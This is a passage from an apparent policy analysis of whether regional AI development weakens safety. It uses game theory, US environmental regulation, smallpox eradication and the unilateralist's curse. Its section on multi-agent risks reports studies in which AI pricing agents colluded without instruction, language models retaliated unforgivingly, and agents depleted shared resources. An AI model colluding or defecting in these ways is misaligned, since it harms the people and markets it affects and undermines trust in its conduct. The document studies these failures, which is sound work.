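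For these basic tests, skilled people and lasting institutions are harder to find than computing power. A developer who adapts open weights already has full access to the model, and Chu and colleagues needed only one processor to train their filter. Singapore has shown that many people can help if someone organises them. In late 2024, over 350 participants from nine countries tested four models for bias, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*.

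Fewer institutes run tests independently than contribute to them. Adan and colleagues examined the institutes' three published joint exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, but the public record shows no case of it running a model. There is no recorded case of Canada's institute running one either, so national wealth can't be the only reason for the difference in roles. The record doesn't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

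A study of twelve African evaluation projects found that all depended on temporary resources, such as research grants and free computing credits from technology companies. None combined a permanent team, its own computing power and several years of funding. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computing power of its own. A project that relies on temporary resources can test a model once, but might not be able to test the next version.

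Smaller countries could share the work, for example by jointly testing models in Swahili. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead part of the testing. At present, a small country's developer can probably check for everyday harms with some outside help. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes rarer expertise and secure facilities, and a good score on any of the tests above wouldn't rule that out.

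## Whether jurisdictions lower safety standards to compete

A government that knows how to test AI models might still not require the tests, because it fears that strict rules would drive AI companies abroad. If every government reasons this way, they could all end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted. When more regions set their own rules, each has more rivals to worry about.

### What counts as a race to the bottom

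In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers a standard to gain an advantage, until all are worse off. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, the legal scholar Richard Revesz (1997) notes that this race is structured like a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that both dislike.

Suppose two regions compete for AI companies whose investment is worth $8 billion. If both regions require companies to test models before release, or neither does, each attracts $4 billion. If only one region drops the rule, it attracts $7 billion. Dropping the rule also causes $2 billion of harm in the region that drops it.

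| | Region B keeps the rule | Region B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Region A keeps the rule | $4 billion each | A gets $1 billion, B gets $5 billion |
| Region A drops the rule | A gets $5 billion, B gets $1 billion | $2 billion each |

Each region gains $1 billion by dropping the rule, whatever its neighbour does. So both drop it, and each ends up with $2 billion instead of $4 billion.

Changing one payoff can stop this. Suppose a region that keeps the rule also bans sales of untested models, so a region that drops the rule alone loses $2 billion in exports. Dropping it alone is then worth $3 billion instead of $5 billion, less than the $4 billion from keeping it. If both regions start with the rule, neither has a reason to drop it unless it expects the other to do so first.

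The race also disappears if companies care less about the rule. If a region attracted only $5 billion of the investment by being the only one to drop the rule, each region would do better to keep it, whatever its neighbour did.

Weak rules can have several other causes:

- Different preferences: a country may care more about growth than about a given risk, and would choose weak rules even if it had no competitors.
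- Efficient competition: a rule may cost more than the harm it prevents, so that everyone gains when competition removes it.
- Spillovers: a country may allow a danger because most of the harm falls on people abroad.
- Political failure: an industry may have more influence over a government than the people it puts at risk.

One test for a race to the bottom is whether a government would keep its strict rule if it were sure its rivals would keep theirs. A government in such a race would keep the rule, whereas one that cares little about the risk, or that an industry has captured, would drop it anyway.

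### When competition is harmless

In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), the economists Oates and Schwab described conditions under which competition produces the right standards. In their model, jurisdictions compete for investment, which raises local wages but brings pollution. Each jurisdiction chooses a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. Capital moves freely, workers stay where they are, and no pollution crosses a border. Each jurisdiction is also too small to affect what investors earn nationally.

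For example, a town might be able to attract a factory by loosening its pollution limit. If residents would earn $10 million more but suffer damage they value at $12 million, the town would refuse, even if all its neighbours had looser limits. If the damage were only $8 million, the town would rightly accept the factory.

This works only if the factory's taxes just cover the services it uses, such as police and fire protection. If the factory paid $3 million more than that, the town would gain $13 million in return for $12 million of damage, so it would loosen its limit too far. Revesz points out that a town can also make the opposite mistake. If it offers a $3 million subsidy, it gains only $7 million, so it turns away a factory that would do $8 million of damage, even though the extra wages would outweigh the damage.

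Revesz used this model in 1992 to attack the usual case for federal environmental standards, and restated his argument in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997). He argued that states competing for industry are selling the right to locate within their borders, and that competition between sellers is usually good. He accepted that states sometimes behave strategically, but this can make standards too strict when a state has market power, as well as too lax when a company does.

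A few companies build the leading AI models, and most of the countries that want their investment are small, which suggests that those countries will set lax safety standards to attract it. California and the European Union have enough customers or engineers to resist pressure to lower theirs.

Revesz also doubted that a common rule would end a race if there was one. Suppose one state attracts companies with weak pollution rules and another with weak rules on worker safety. If the federal government makes both adopt strict pollution rules, the first state may weaken its worker safety rules to keep its factories. Countries that agreed on strict tests for AI models could likewise compete by limiting companies' liability for accidents. The agreement would still be an improvement if the tests prevented much worse harm than the weaker liability rules caused.

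Revesz's critics argued that states don't behave like small sellers in a crowded market. Kirsten Engel rejected the assumption of perfect competition, and Daniel Esty stressed that states act strategically and that spillovers and political failures are common. Revesz replied that neither had shown that strategic behaviour makes standards too low more often than too high. Another critic, Peter Swire, predicted significant failures if Congress repealed its minimum standards.

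Oates himself later called the theory inconclusive. In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001), he wrote that the size of the distortions is the important question, and that there was little evidence about it. If they are small, he thought, the race may be short and inconsequential. A single national standard also has drawbacks, because it will be too strict for some places and too lax for others.

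The two sides disagree less about spillovers. Revesz considers them a compelling reason for central rules when the states can't strike a bargain themselves, but he warns that a badly designed rule can make spillovers worse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited how polluted the air in each area could be. States could meet the limit by encouraging factories to build taller smokestacks, which sent the pollution to other states. The number of stacks in the country higher than 500 feet rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985.

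An AI agreement that counted only the harm inside each country would have the same flaw, since a government could comply by letting its companies sell their riskiest services abroad. Oates and Schwab's model, in which competition is harmless, is therefore somewhat relevant to rules on chatbots for children, but has very little relevance to rules on pathogens, where most of the harm would fall on other countries.

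### Races between companies

When governments race, each lowers its legal requirements to attract investment. Companies can race even within a single country and when no government weakens its laws, with each cutting its own precautions to finish first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

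The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team could catch up with the strongest by abandoning all precautions. If µ is 10, doing so closes only a tenth of the gap between them. A second number, e, or "enmity", measures how much a team minds losing. It is 0 if the team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

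Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ/(en)

as long as µ is less than en. If µ is larger, teams take full precautions. More teams mean less safety because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI riskier.

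The results change when teams know more. The table gives the chance of a disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

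Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, a team takes risks when its capability is low. With five teams, it is less likely that all of them are weak, so the winner is less likely to have taken risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close behind, and the runner-up tends to be closer when there are more teams.

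The number of regional models is a poor guide to the danger of racing, because most national models are too far behind the frontier to put much pressure on the leaders. A single regional project that nearly caught up could matter more than fifty that remained far behind. Rivalry between governments might also increase the danger, if a national team would rather risk an accident than see a hostile country win.

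The model implies that public test scores can encourage companies to take risks by showing them how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust and make agreements harder to reach. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, though that would concentrate power.

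The percentages are only illustrative. The model has no regulators or customers who might punish carelessness, and it assumes that the first AI built decides the outcome permanently. By contrast, a company that releases a new chatbot every few months can lose business over a bad one and fix the problems in the next. The model fits best if one company could gain a lead that its rivals could never close.

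### What American states did about pollution

The best evidence on whether governments lower standards to compete comes from American environmental rules, and some of it counts against the idea. By 1956 there were 82 local programmes to control air pollution, long before the federal standards of 1970. Oates reports Goklany's finding that average concentrations of particulates fell substantially between 1958 and 1970 across about 80 urban and 20 rural areas. However, national emissions of carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide kept growing until 1970 despite these local efforts.

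In the 1980s the Reagan administration handed more environmental responsibility to the states and cut federal funding. If states were competing for business by lowering their standards, pollution control should have weakened. List and Gerking compared environmental quality and spending on pollution control before and during Reagan's presidency, and found mostly improvements or no clear change. Millimet predicted spending from earlier patterns and found that companies spent more than predicted.

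A more direct test is how states react to one another. In a race to the bottom, a state would relax its rules when its rivals are laxer but not tighten them when its rivals are stricter. Fredriksson and Millimet found the opposite in data on pollution control spending from 1977 to 1994. Strict neighbours led states to raise their standards, while lax ones had no apparent effect.

Company spending is an indirect measure of what governments do. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) instead studied how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. States clearly reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but sometimes by enforcing more and sometimes by enforcing less. In a related paper, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007), he tested whether there was a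 race to the bottom among the most vulnerable states, meaning those with small or slow-growing economies, industries that could easily move, or many polluting companies. Only a small economy seemed to make a state more responsive to its competitors, and the evidence for that was modest.

*Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods, 2006) found something closer to a race to the bottom in how states enforced surface-mining rules. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors', but not when it was laxer.

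Konisky and Woods later worked together on *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, which examined 35 years of enforcement of mining and air pollution rules and found robust evidence of the one-sided pattern that the theory predicts. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. This study is the best reason to think that the race is real, because it covers more than twice as many years as Konisky's earlier one. However, it covers fewer kinds of rule, and it didn't measure how much more pollution people breathed when enforcement fell.

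Competition can also stop states from raising their standards. Many US states have laws that forbid their environmental agencies to regulate more strictly than the federal government. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped these laws spread. In a survey by the National Association of Clean Air Agencies, 53 percent of the 43 state agencies that replied couldn't exceed federal requirements, or could do so only in special circumstances (NACAA, 2014).

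Oates notes that some states regulate pesticides and hazardous waste more strictly than federal law requires. Around 2000, a substantial number also exceeded federal standards in at least one part of their clean air programmes, and demand from citizens explained this better than economic pressure did.

American states sometimes seem to relax regulation to compete, especially by weakening enforcement, but not everywhere or without limit. One reason for the limit may be that the rules they enforce are federal minimum standards. These studies can't show how far states would go without such standards, and countries that regulate AI have few binding ones in common. If countries ever adopt common minimum standards, the studies suggest that enforcement could still weaken. A government could keep a testing rule on its books while it hired fewer inspectors and stopped asking difficult questions.

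Whether companies would move is also uncertain. Early research found little sign that environmental rules affected where companies invested. Later work found that they do, although the cost of controlling pollution is usually modest compared with other costs. An AI company can't easily move a data centre, but it can choose where to build the next one. A threat to leave might work even if the company is bluffing, because officials can't tell whether it is.

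### When strict rules spread

In 1967 California introduced car emissions standards that later became the basis for federal ones. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this kind of upward pull on standards the California effect. Carmakers wanted to sell in a large, rich market, and it was often cheaper to build one cleaner car than two versions. Once they met the strict standard, they also had a reason to want their competitors to meet it.

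Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, called the European Union's version of this the Brussels effect. She argued that a jurisdiction's rules spread abroad when five conditions hold:

- It has a large market.
- It has the expertise and authority to enforce its rules.
- It chooses strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily leave, such as consumers.
- Companies find it impractical to make a separate version for other markets.

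The last two conditions help explain why rules for cars work differently from rules for factories. A manufacturer can avoid a rule about how it makes goods by moving its factory, but moving doesn't exempt a carmaker from a rule about cars sold in California, because its customers are still there.

Safety rules for AI can depend on where a model is trained or where it is offered. If Europe required tests only for models trained in Europe, developers could train them elsewhere. If it required tests for every model offered to Europeans, training abroad wouldn't avoid them. A company could still choose not to sell there, as Apple and Meta did with some AI products in the European Union in 2024.

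How far such a rule spreads also depends on what it changes. Training a leading model is so expensive that a developer would probably not repeat it for one market, so a rule that led the developer to train out a dangerous ability would tend to protect users everywhere. But if a rule covered which answers a chatbot may give, the developer could add only a local filter and leave the model unchanged in other countries.

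A country that relies on global models can benefit from another country's strict safety rules without passing any itself. It loses some of this benefit if it switches to a model built locally for local use, because the developers don't need to satisfy regulators in Brussels or California. Regional models can therefore reduce the influence of strict rules abroad even if no government deliberately lowers its standards. The loss would be smaller if the regional developer started from a base model that had already passed the tests required under those rules, as long as local training didn't remove the model's safeguards.

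Cases like California's car emissions rules show that strict rules can spread, but not how often they do. Vogel and Bradford had good reason to study famous successes, but a strict rule that every other country ignored is less likely to inspire a term like "the California effect".

### The AI record since 2025

In 2025 New York followed California in regulating the most advanced models, so American states were not simply competing to have the weakest AI laws. Colorado moved the other way in August, when it postponed from February to June 2026 a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Its governor had worried from the start that the law would discourage innovation, which is consistent with states competing to loosen their rules, but he also complained about the burden of different rules in every state.

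Most of the pressure against state laws came from the federal government and from companies. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress ended the year without passing a law to override the states.

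Federal pre-emption, which overrides state laws, would end any race among the states. It could set a federal minimum standard, which would stop states from going too low, or it could ban state rules without replacing them, which would leave no standard at all. Supporters of pre-emption argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. That would be a race between countries, but many of them also opposed the rules on their merits, so they might have wanted weaker ones even without Chinese competition.

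The evidence from Europe is just as mixed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, and the proposal allowed a delay until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. This was partly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. But the Commission also presented the change as part of a drive to make Europe more competitive, and European companies had lobbied for a pause.

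The proposal didn't postpone the Act's main duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. These include duties to assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models. The delay is therefore some evidence of competitive pressure on European rules, but weak evidence that jurisdictions are competing to loosen the rules that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

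Some countries openly advertise light regulation. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that imposes no fines, and its government said it wanted Japan to be the most AI-friendly country in the world. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Both countries clearly want investment, but Japan had no strict AI law to weaken, and South Korea was adding rules, even if it was slow to enforce them. Calling either case a race to the bottom would require evidence that the government would have chosen stricter rules if its competitors had.

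The clearest example of competitive pressure comes from a company, Anthropic, which promised in 2023 to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections.

That is almost exactly the reasoning in the payoff table, and it suggests that Anthropic would accept a limit that also applied to its competitors. But a company has an interest in giving this explanation, because a pause would also cost it revenue. A company can also drop a promise to pause and still keep the safeguards on its existing models.

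Regional rules had little to do with that decision. OpenAI and Google are in the same country as Anthropic, so one American law could set a common minimum for all three. It wouldn't bind Chinese developers unless they wanted to sell in the United States.

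## Dangers that every region must help prevent

Regions can all want safety and still fail to achieve it, even when none of them gains by lowering its standards. In a coordination failure, each region's precautions are worthwhile only if the others take them too, and no region can be sure that they will. In a race to the bottom, by contrast, each region gains by lowering its standards whatever the others do.

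Suppose twenty regions each have a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Securing a model costs $3 billion. If all twenty regions do it, each avoids a loss of $10 billion, but one unsecured model is enough to cause the disaster. If a region thinks each of the other nineteen is 95 percent likely to secure its model, it estimates a 38 percent chance that all of them will. Securing its own model is then worth an expected $3.8 billion, so it pays the $3 billion. If it thinks each is only 90 percent likely, the chance drops to 14 percent and the expected benefit to $1.4 billion, so it leaves its model unsecured. All twenty regions could end up exposed if each has these small doubts about the others.

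With only two regions, 90 percent confidence would be enough, since securing the model would be worth $9 billion. For dangers like this one, dividing the world into more regions makes it harder to trust that everyone will do their part. Real precautions are usually less all-or-nothing. Securing nineteen models out of twenty, for example, still helps because it leaves criminals with fewer to steal.

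### Weakest links, best shots and total effort

A public good is something that everyone benefits from, including those who didn't help to provide it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added cases in which only the smallest contribution counts, or only the largest. Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), sorted global public goods in much the same way. AI safety has examples of each type:

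- Weakest link: the smallest contribution decides the result. Containing dangerous models is close to this, because a thief needs only one place that guards its weights badly.
- Best shot: the largest contribution decides. If one laboratory discovers a reliable alignment method and publishes it, nobody else has to repeat the research.
- Total effort: the contributions add up. Twenty countries that report AI-assisted fraud will probably spot a new method sooner than one country would.

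The type determines whether having many centres helps. Suppose each region's effort gets a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The table shows the average result:

| | 1 region | 5 regions | 20 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score (weakest link) | 50 | 17 | 5 |
| Highest score (best shot) | 50 | 83 | 95 |

A common minimum would remove most of the disadvantage. If every region had to score at least 40, the lowest of the twenty scores would rise from about 5 to 40, and the highest would stay at about 95.

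Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* found a similar pattern in a model of people who maintain a computer system together. When reliability depends on their total effort, the person who gains most relative to the burden of the work does all of it and the others free-ride. A bigger group is more likely to include someone highly motivated, so the system becomes more reliable. When reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort, the least motivated person sets the level. The system then becomes less reliable as the group grows, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone who hardly cares.

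An advantage of weakest-link goods is that nobody can leave the work to others, because one person's failure spoils the result for everyone, including that person. Hirshleifer therefore predicted that weakest-link goods would be underprovided less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed that people free-ride least in the weakest-link case and most in the best-shot case. In Varian's model, any number of identical people will choose the ideal level of effort for a weakest-link good if they trust one another to do the same.

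Weakest-link problems therefore come mainly from doubt and from differences between regions. A poor region may be unable to afford good security, and one that fears AI less may not want to pay for it. Richer regions have a selfish reason to help, since better security at home won't protect them from a theft abroad.

In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett explains that one country will often provide a best-shot good alone if its own benefit exceeds the cost. If an alignment method cost $20 billion to discover and was worth $30 billion to the United States, Americans would have reason to pay for it even if everyone else used it for free. If it was worth $8 billion to each of five regions, none would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $40 billion. They would have to pool their money, as European countries did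 for the particle physics laboratory CERN.

Funders also tend to choose which problems researchers study. In 2000, only about 10 percent of global spending on medical research went to diseases that made up 90 percent of the burden on the world's poorest people. Alignment research could be similarly lopsided, producing methods that work well in English but badly in Yoruba. Regional research would be most useful for filling such gaps, even if regional laboratories never found the main breakthrough.

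An alignment method needs to be discovered only once, but for the worst dangers, protection may require every developer of a sufficiently powerful model to adopt it. Some developers may leave it out if it makes their models slower or more expensive.

The success of monitoring can depend on the regions' total effort or on the weakest region's effort. In Varian's model, the total effort that identical participants make voluntarily stays the same as their number grows, although the ideal total rises. Twenty regions might therefore do no more monitoring in total than one would alone. And if a dangerous incident begins in a region that hides it, even good monitoring elsewhere may detect it too late. When SARS emerged in China, the authorities kept the outbreak secret while it spread abroad. International rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China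 had no legal duty to report SARS.

### How the world eradicated smallpox

Eradicating a disease is the clearest weakest-link good, because one infected country can reinfect all the others. Campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed. Smallpox still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967, but the campaign against it succeeded, and experts certified its eradication in December 1979 (Bhattacharya, 2008, *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*).

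Countries did not all join the campaign against smallpox at once. In 1960 a conference of the World Health Organization (WHO) urged them to synchronise their campaigns, to stop what *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* calls "ping-pong smallpox", in which countries kept reinfecting one another. Brazil and many African countries declined to start vaccination programmes. From 1967 the WHO had funds set aside for smallpox, which helped it persuade countries to expand their programmes. *Rethinking malaria* also credits strong backing from the United States and the Soviet Union.

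The smallpox eradication campaign cost countries where the disease was endemic about $200 million and international donors $98 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. It saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. According to Barrett's chapter, the long-run benefits were 459 times the international aid.

Barrett thinks that incentives favoured the campaign to eradicate smallpox. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one could do the same and never pay for mass vaccination again, so nobody had to threaten it. Yet he reports that voluntary donations only trickled in, even when the disease survived only in the Horn of Africa. Historians of the campaign wrote that the gap between success and failure "was a narrow one". If such a favourable case nearly failed, good intentions are unlikely to be enough in a harder one.

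The smallpox eradication campaign, however, suggests that countries that all need the same result can use different methods to reach it. The campaign remained a collection of national programmes, each working through its own health system. A common rule for AI could likewise require that outsiders be unable to steal a dangerous model, and leave each region to decide how to guard it.

Containing AI models is harder than eradicating smallpox in several respects. Smallpox causes a visible rash, whereas someone can hide a copy of a model's weights on a few hard drives. Eradication also let countries stop paying for vaccination, but developers keep building new models, so the cost of guarding them continues. And a country lost nothing by getting rid of smallpox, while one that keeps a powerful model closed may give up income and influence. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination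 and Eradication?* notes that if the last country with a disease has no reason to eliminate it, the others must offer it rewards or threaten it with penalties. AI will probably produce more reluctant countries than smallpox did.

### Attackers choose the least protected model

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combined software that others had designed for testing an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Such resellers sell access to a company's model without its permission.

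Suppose there are twenty equally capable models. Nineteen refuse 99 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack, and one refuses 10 percent. The average refusal rate is about 95 percent, but an attacker who tries a few models will soon settle on the one that rarely refuses. A hospital in a country with strict AI rules is then exposed to attacks that the other nineteen would have refused to help with.

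The danger a model poses depends as much on its capability as on its safeguards. A poorly protected regional model adds little danger if criminals can already download a better one. Most national models are far behind the frontier, so weakening their safeguards may make little difference to skilled attackers, though it could still help local fraudsters who want a model fluent in Javanese. The greater worry is that a region publishes a model close to the frontier, which could make attackers everywhere more capable.

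One global model wouldn't close this route completely, since some attackers were buying access to company models from illegal resellers. A company can at least cut off an attacker's account once it detects it, but nobody can cut off access to a model that attackers run on their own computers.

The evidence so far concerns harm that countries can recover from. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes attackers who exploited known weaknesses. AI tools made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. Organisations can protect themselves by fixing those weaknesses, whatever other countries do. Defence against a contagious pathogen would depend much more on other countries, and in that case the least protected capable model could matter far more.

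### When one region decides for everyone

A well-meaning region can also endanger others. Suppose several regions could each publish a powerful model, and each tries to work out whether this would benefit the world. If publishing would be harmful, most of them may judge correctly, but the harm still occurs if even one region wrongly expects a benefit and publishes. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse.

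In their model, each actor estimates the value of an act with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one goes ahead when it shouldn't, just as adding independent systems makes it more likely that at least one fails.

Say the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One actor wrongly proceeds 16 percent of the time. The other rows of the table show more harmful acts:

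| True value of the act | 1 actor | 5 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The curse is strongest for acts that are only moderately harmful, because few actors will mistake an obvious disaster for a good idea. But this depends on how uncertain the actors are. If the true value is −3 and the standard deviation is also 3, the chances are the same as in the first row. Estimates of what a new AI model might do could easily be that uncertain.

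The figures also assume that the errors are independent. When regions rely on the same research, it is less likely that only one of them will be too optimistic, but more likely that they will all be wrong together.

In one of the paper's examples, any of twenty technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the other goes ahead. In a real case, Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

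Actors who know about the curse can reduce it by deferring to one another. They can share their evidence, though this may be unsafe if the evidence explains how to build a weapon. Without communicating, each can also consider what the act is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, and require a higher estimate before going ahead. Under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, four actors should each require an estimated value of at least 1. If the true value is −1, this cuts the chance that at least one of them goes ahead from 50 percent to 9 percent.

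A majority vote works even better. With five actors and a true value of −1, a majority wrongly approves the act about 3 percent of the time. With twenty actors, the chance is below 0.01 percent. Requiring the support of only one other actor is a much weaker safeguard. At least two of the twenty will make the same mistake 85 percent of the time, so a region that wants to publish a dangerous model could probably find an ally.

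Obeying the law often avoids the unilateralist's curse within a country, because a legislature or regulator decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this doesn't work between countries, since the country with the most favourable view of an act is the most likely to permit it. This is a strong argument against leaving irreversible releases to regional law, even if every region has an honest and competent regulator.

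A vote raises its own problems. If only regions capable of the act may vote, those that never developed the technology because they considered it dangerous have no say. A region that intends to go ahead regardless of the result might also still want to vote on what the others may do.

### When one region can block everyone

Rules that require unanimous consent lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose an act has a true value of +1, and each of twenty actors has a 16 percent chance of thinking it harmful. If all of them must agree, at least one will block it 97 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and cite vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. An AI agreement that let any member block the release of a new safety tool could leave everyone less safe.

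For a powerful model, a wrong veto usually does less harm than a wrong release, because the region can ask again next year but nobody can recall published weights. This changes when delay is itself dangerous, for example when researchers want to publish a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among them would have kept the documents secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that the vote could have included outsiders. They also accept that more unilateral action might do good where people are already too deferential. Ellsberg's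 example gives little support for letting one region risk a pandemic, because his leak exposed what one government had concealed, whereas a pandemic would affect people in countries that had no part in the decision.

### AI agents that serve different sides

AI agents increasingly act on behalf of particular people, companies or governments, which researchers call their principals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but should be competing, for example by keeping prices high.

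Aligning each agent with its own principal doesn't prevent conflict. Suppose two countries share a river, and each has an agent that manages irrigation exactly as its government wants. If both agents take all the water that would help their own farmers, the river may run dry even though neither agent malfunctioned. An agent less devoted to its own side might have left more for the neighbours. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that conflict can persist whenever the principals' interests diverge.

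Using one global model would not solve this on its own, because both governments could run copies of it with opposite instructions. In an experiment by Piatti and colleagues (2024), five AI agents shared a resource, such as a fishing lake, that would collapse if they took too much. All five could be copies of the same model, yet even the most successful model kept the resource going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Current models are much more capable, so the percentage is out of date, but the experiment shows that copies don't automatically cooperate.

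*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites Piatti's work as part of its evidence. Two of its five authors, Leibo and Vezhnevets, also wrote the argument about moral disagreement discussed earlier. "Solipsistic" here means that developers train AI as if the rest of the world won't react to it. In one example, three AI booking services in San Francisco make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking and end up fully booked with empty tables, though every system did its job.

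They conclude that a very capable AI trained this way is unlikely to cooperate well. They cite studies in which AI pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and others in which language models retaliated unforgivingly after a rival defected. In a more hopeful study, competition between groups led agents to cooperate, but the agents met repeatedly and could recognise one another.

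Trivedi and colleagues answer six objections. The most relevant here is that a single well-aligned system would be easier to oversee, because many interacting systems can race, collude or deadlock. They reply that even a single system must deal with people, institutions and other software that react to it, and that there is no backup if its alignment is subtly wrong. The first point is convincing, but the second is weaker as an argument for regional models, because models that share a base or similar training data may have the same flaw.

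Another objection is that competition will favour cooperative systems even if nobody designs them to cooperate. The authors answer that this requires repeated dealings with identifiable partners, and that AI agents are often anonymous or easy to replace. That is true of shopping bots but less true of governments' official agents, since twenty governments deal with one another for decades and remember who broke a promise. Regional agents with a clear public identity could therefore cooperate better than anonymous commercial ones.

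Critics might also expect more capable models to predict how others will react. Trivedi and colleagues reply that others react to the predictions too, which is why better forecasting hasn't made financial markets predictable. They also argue that developers can't simply train models to cooperate, because current training uses fixed feedback, while real users and rivals adapt. Both difficulties are real, but neither reply shows how badly a late-2026 model would do.

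The remaining objections are that existing laws are enough and that AI has not yet caused a catastrophic coordination failure. The authors respond that capable systems could find loopholes faster than regulators close them, and that the damage may be hard to reverse by the time it is undeniable. They also note that cars became safer partly because engineers added seatbelts and airbags, since liability after accidents hadn't been enough.

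The paper makes a good case for testing agents against others that adapt. Before letting agents from different regions bargain over water or electricity, governments could test them against one another in simulations to see whether they reach agreements, keep them and recover after a misunderstanding. The paper doesn't compare regional models with global ones, and most of its examples could occur under either arrangement.

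### Slowing down together

Several AI leaders said in 2026 that development was moving too fast, but agreeing to slow down proved legally risky. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

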